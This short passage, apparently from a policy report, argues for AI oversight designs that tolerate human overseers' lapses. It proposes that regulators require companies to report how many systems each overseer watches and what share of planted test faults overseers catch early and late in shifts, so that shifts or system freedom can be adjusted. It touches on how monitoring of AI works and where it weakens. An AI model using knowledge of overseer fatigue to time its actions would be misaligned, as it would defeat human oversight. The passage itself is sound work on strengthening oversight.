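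The evidence favors designs that tolerate overseers' lapses over attempts to prevent them, but companies have little reason to pay for such designs if nobody checks the results. A regulator could require each company to report how many systems each overseer watches and what share of faults planted as tests they stopped in the first and last hours of their shifts. A company that found a large drop could shorten the shifts or give the system less freedom late in the shift, then run the test again.
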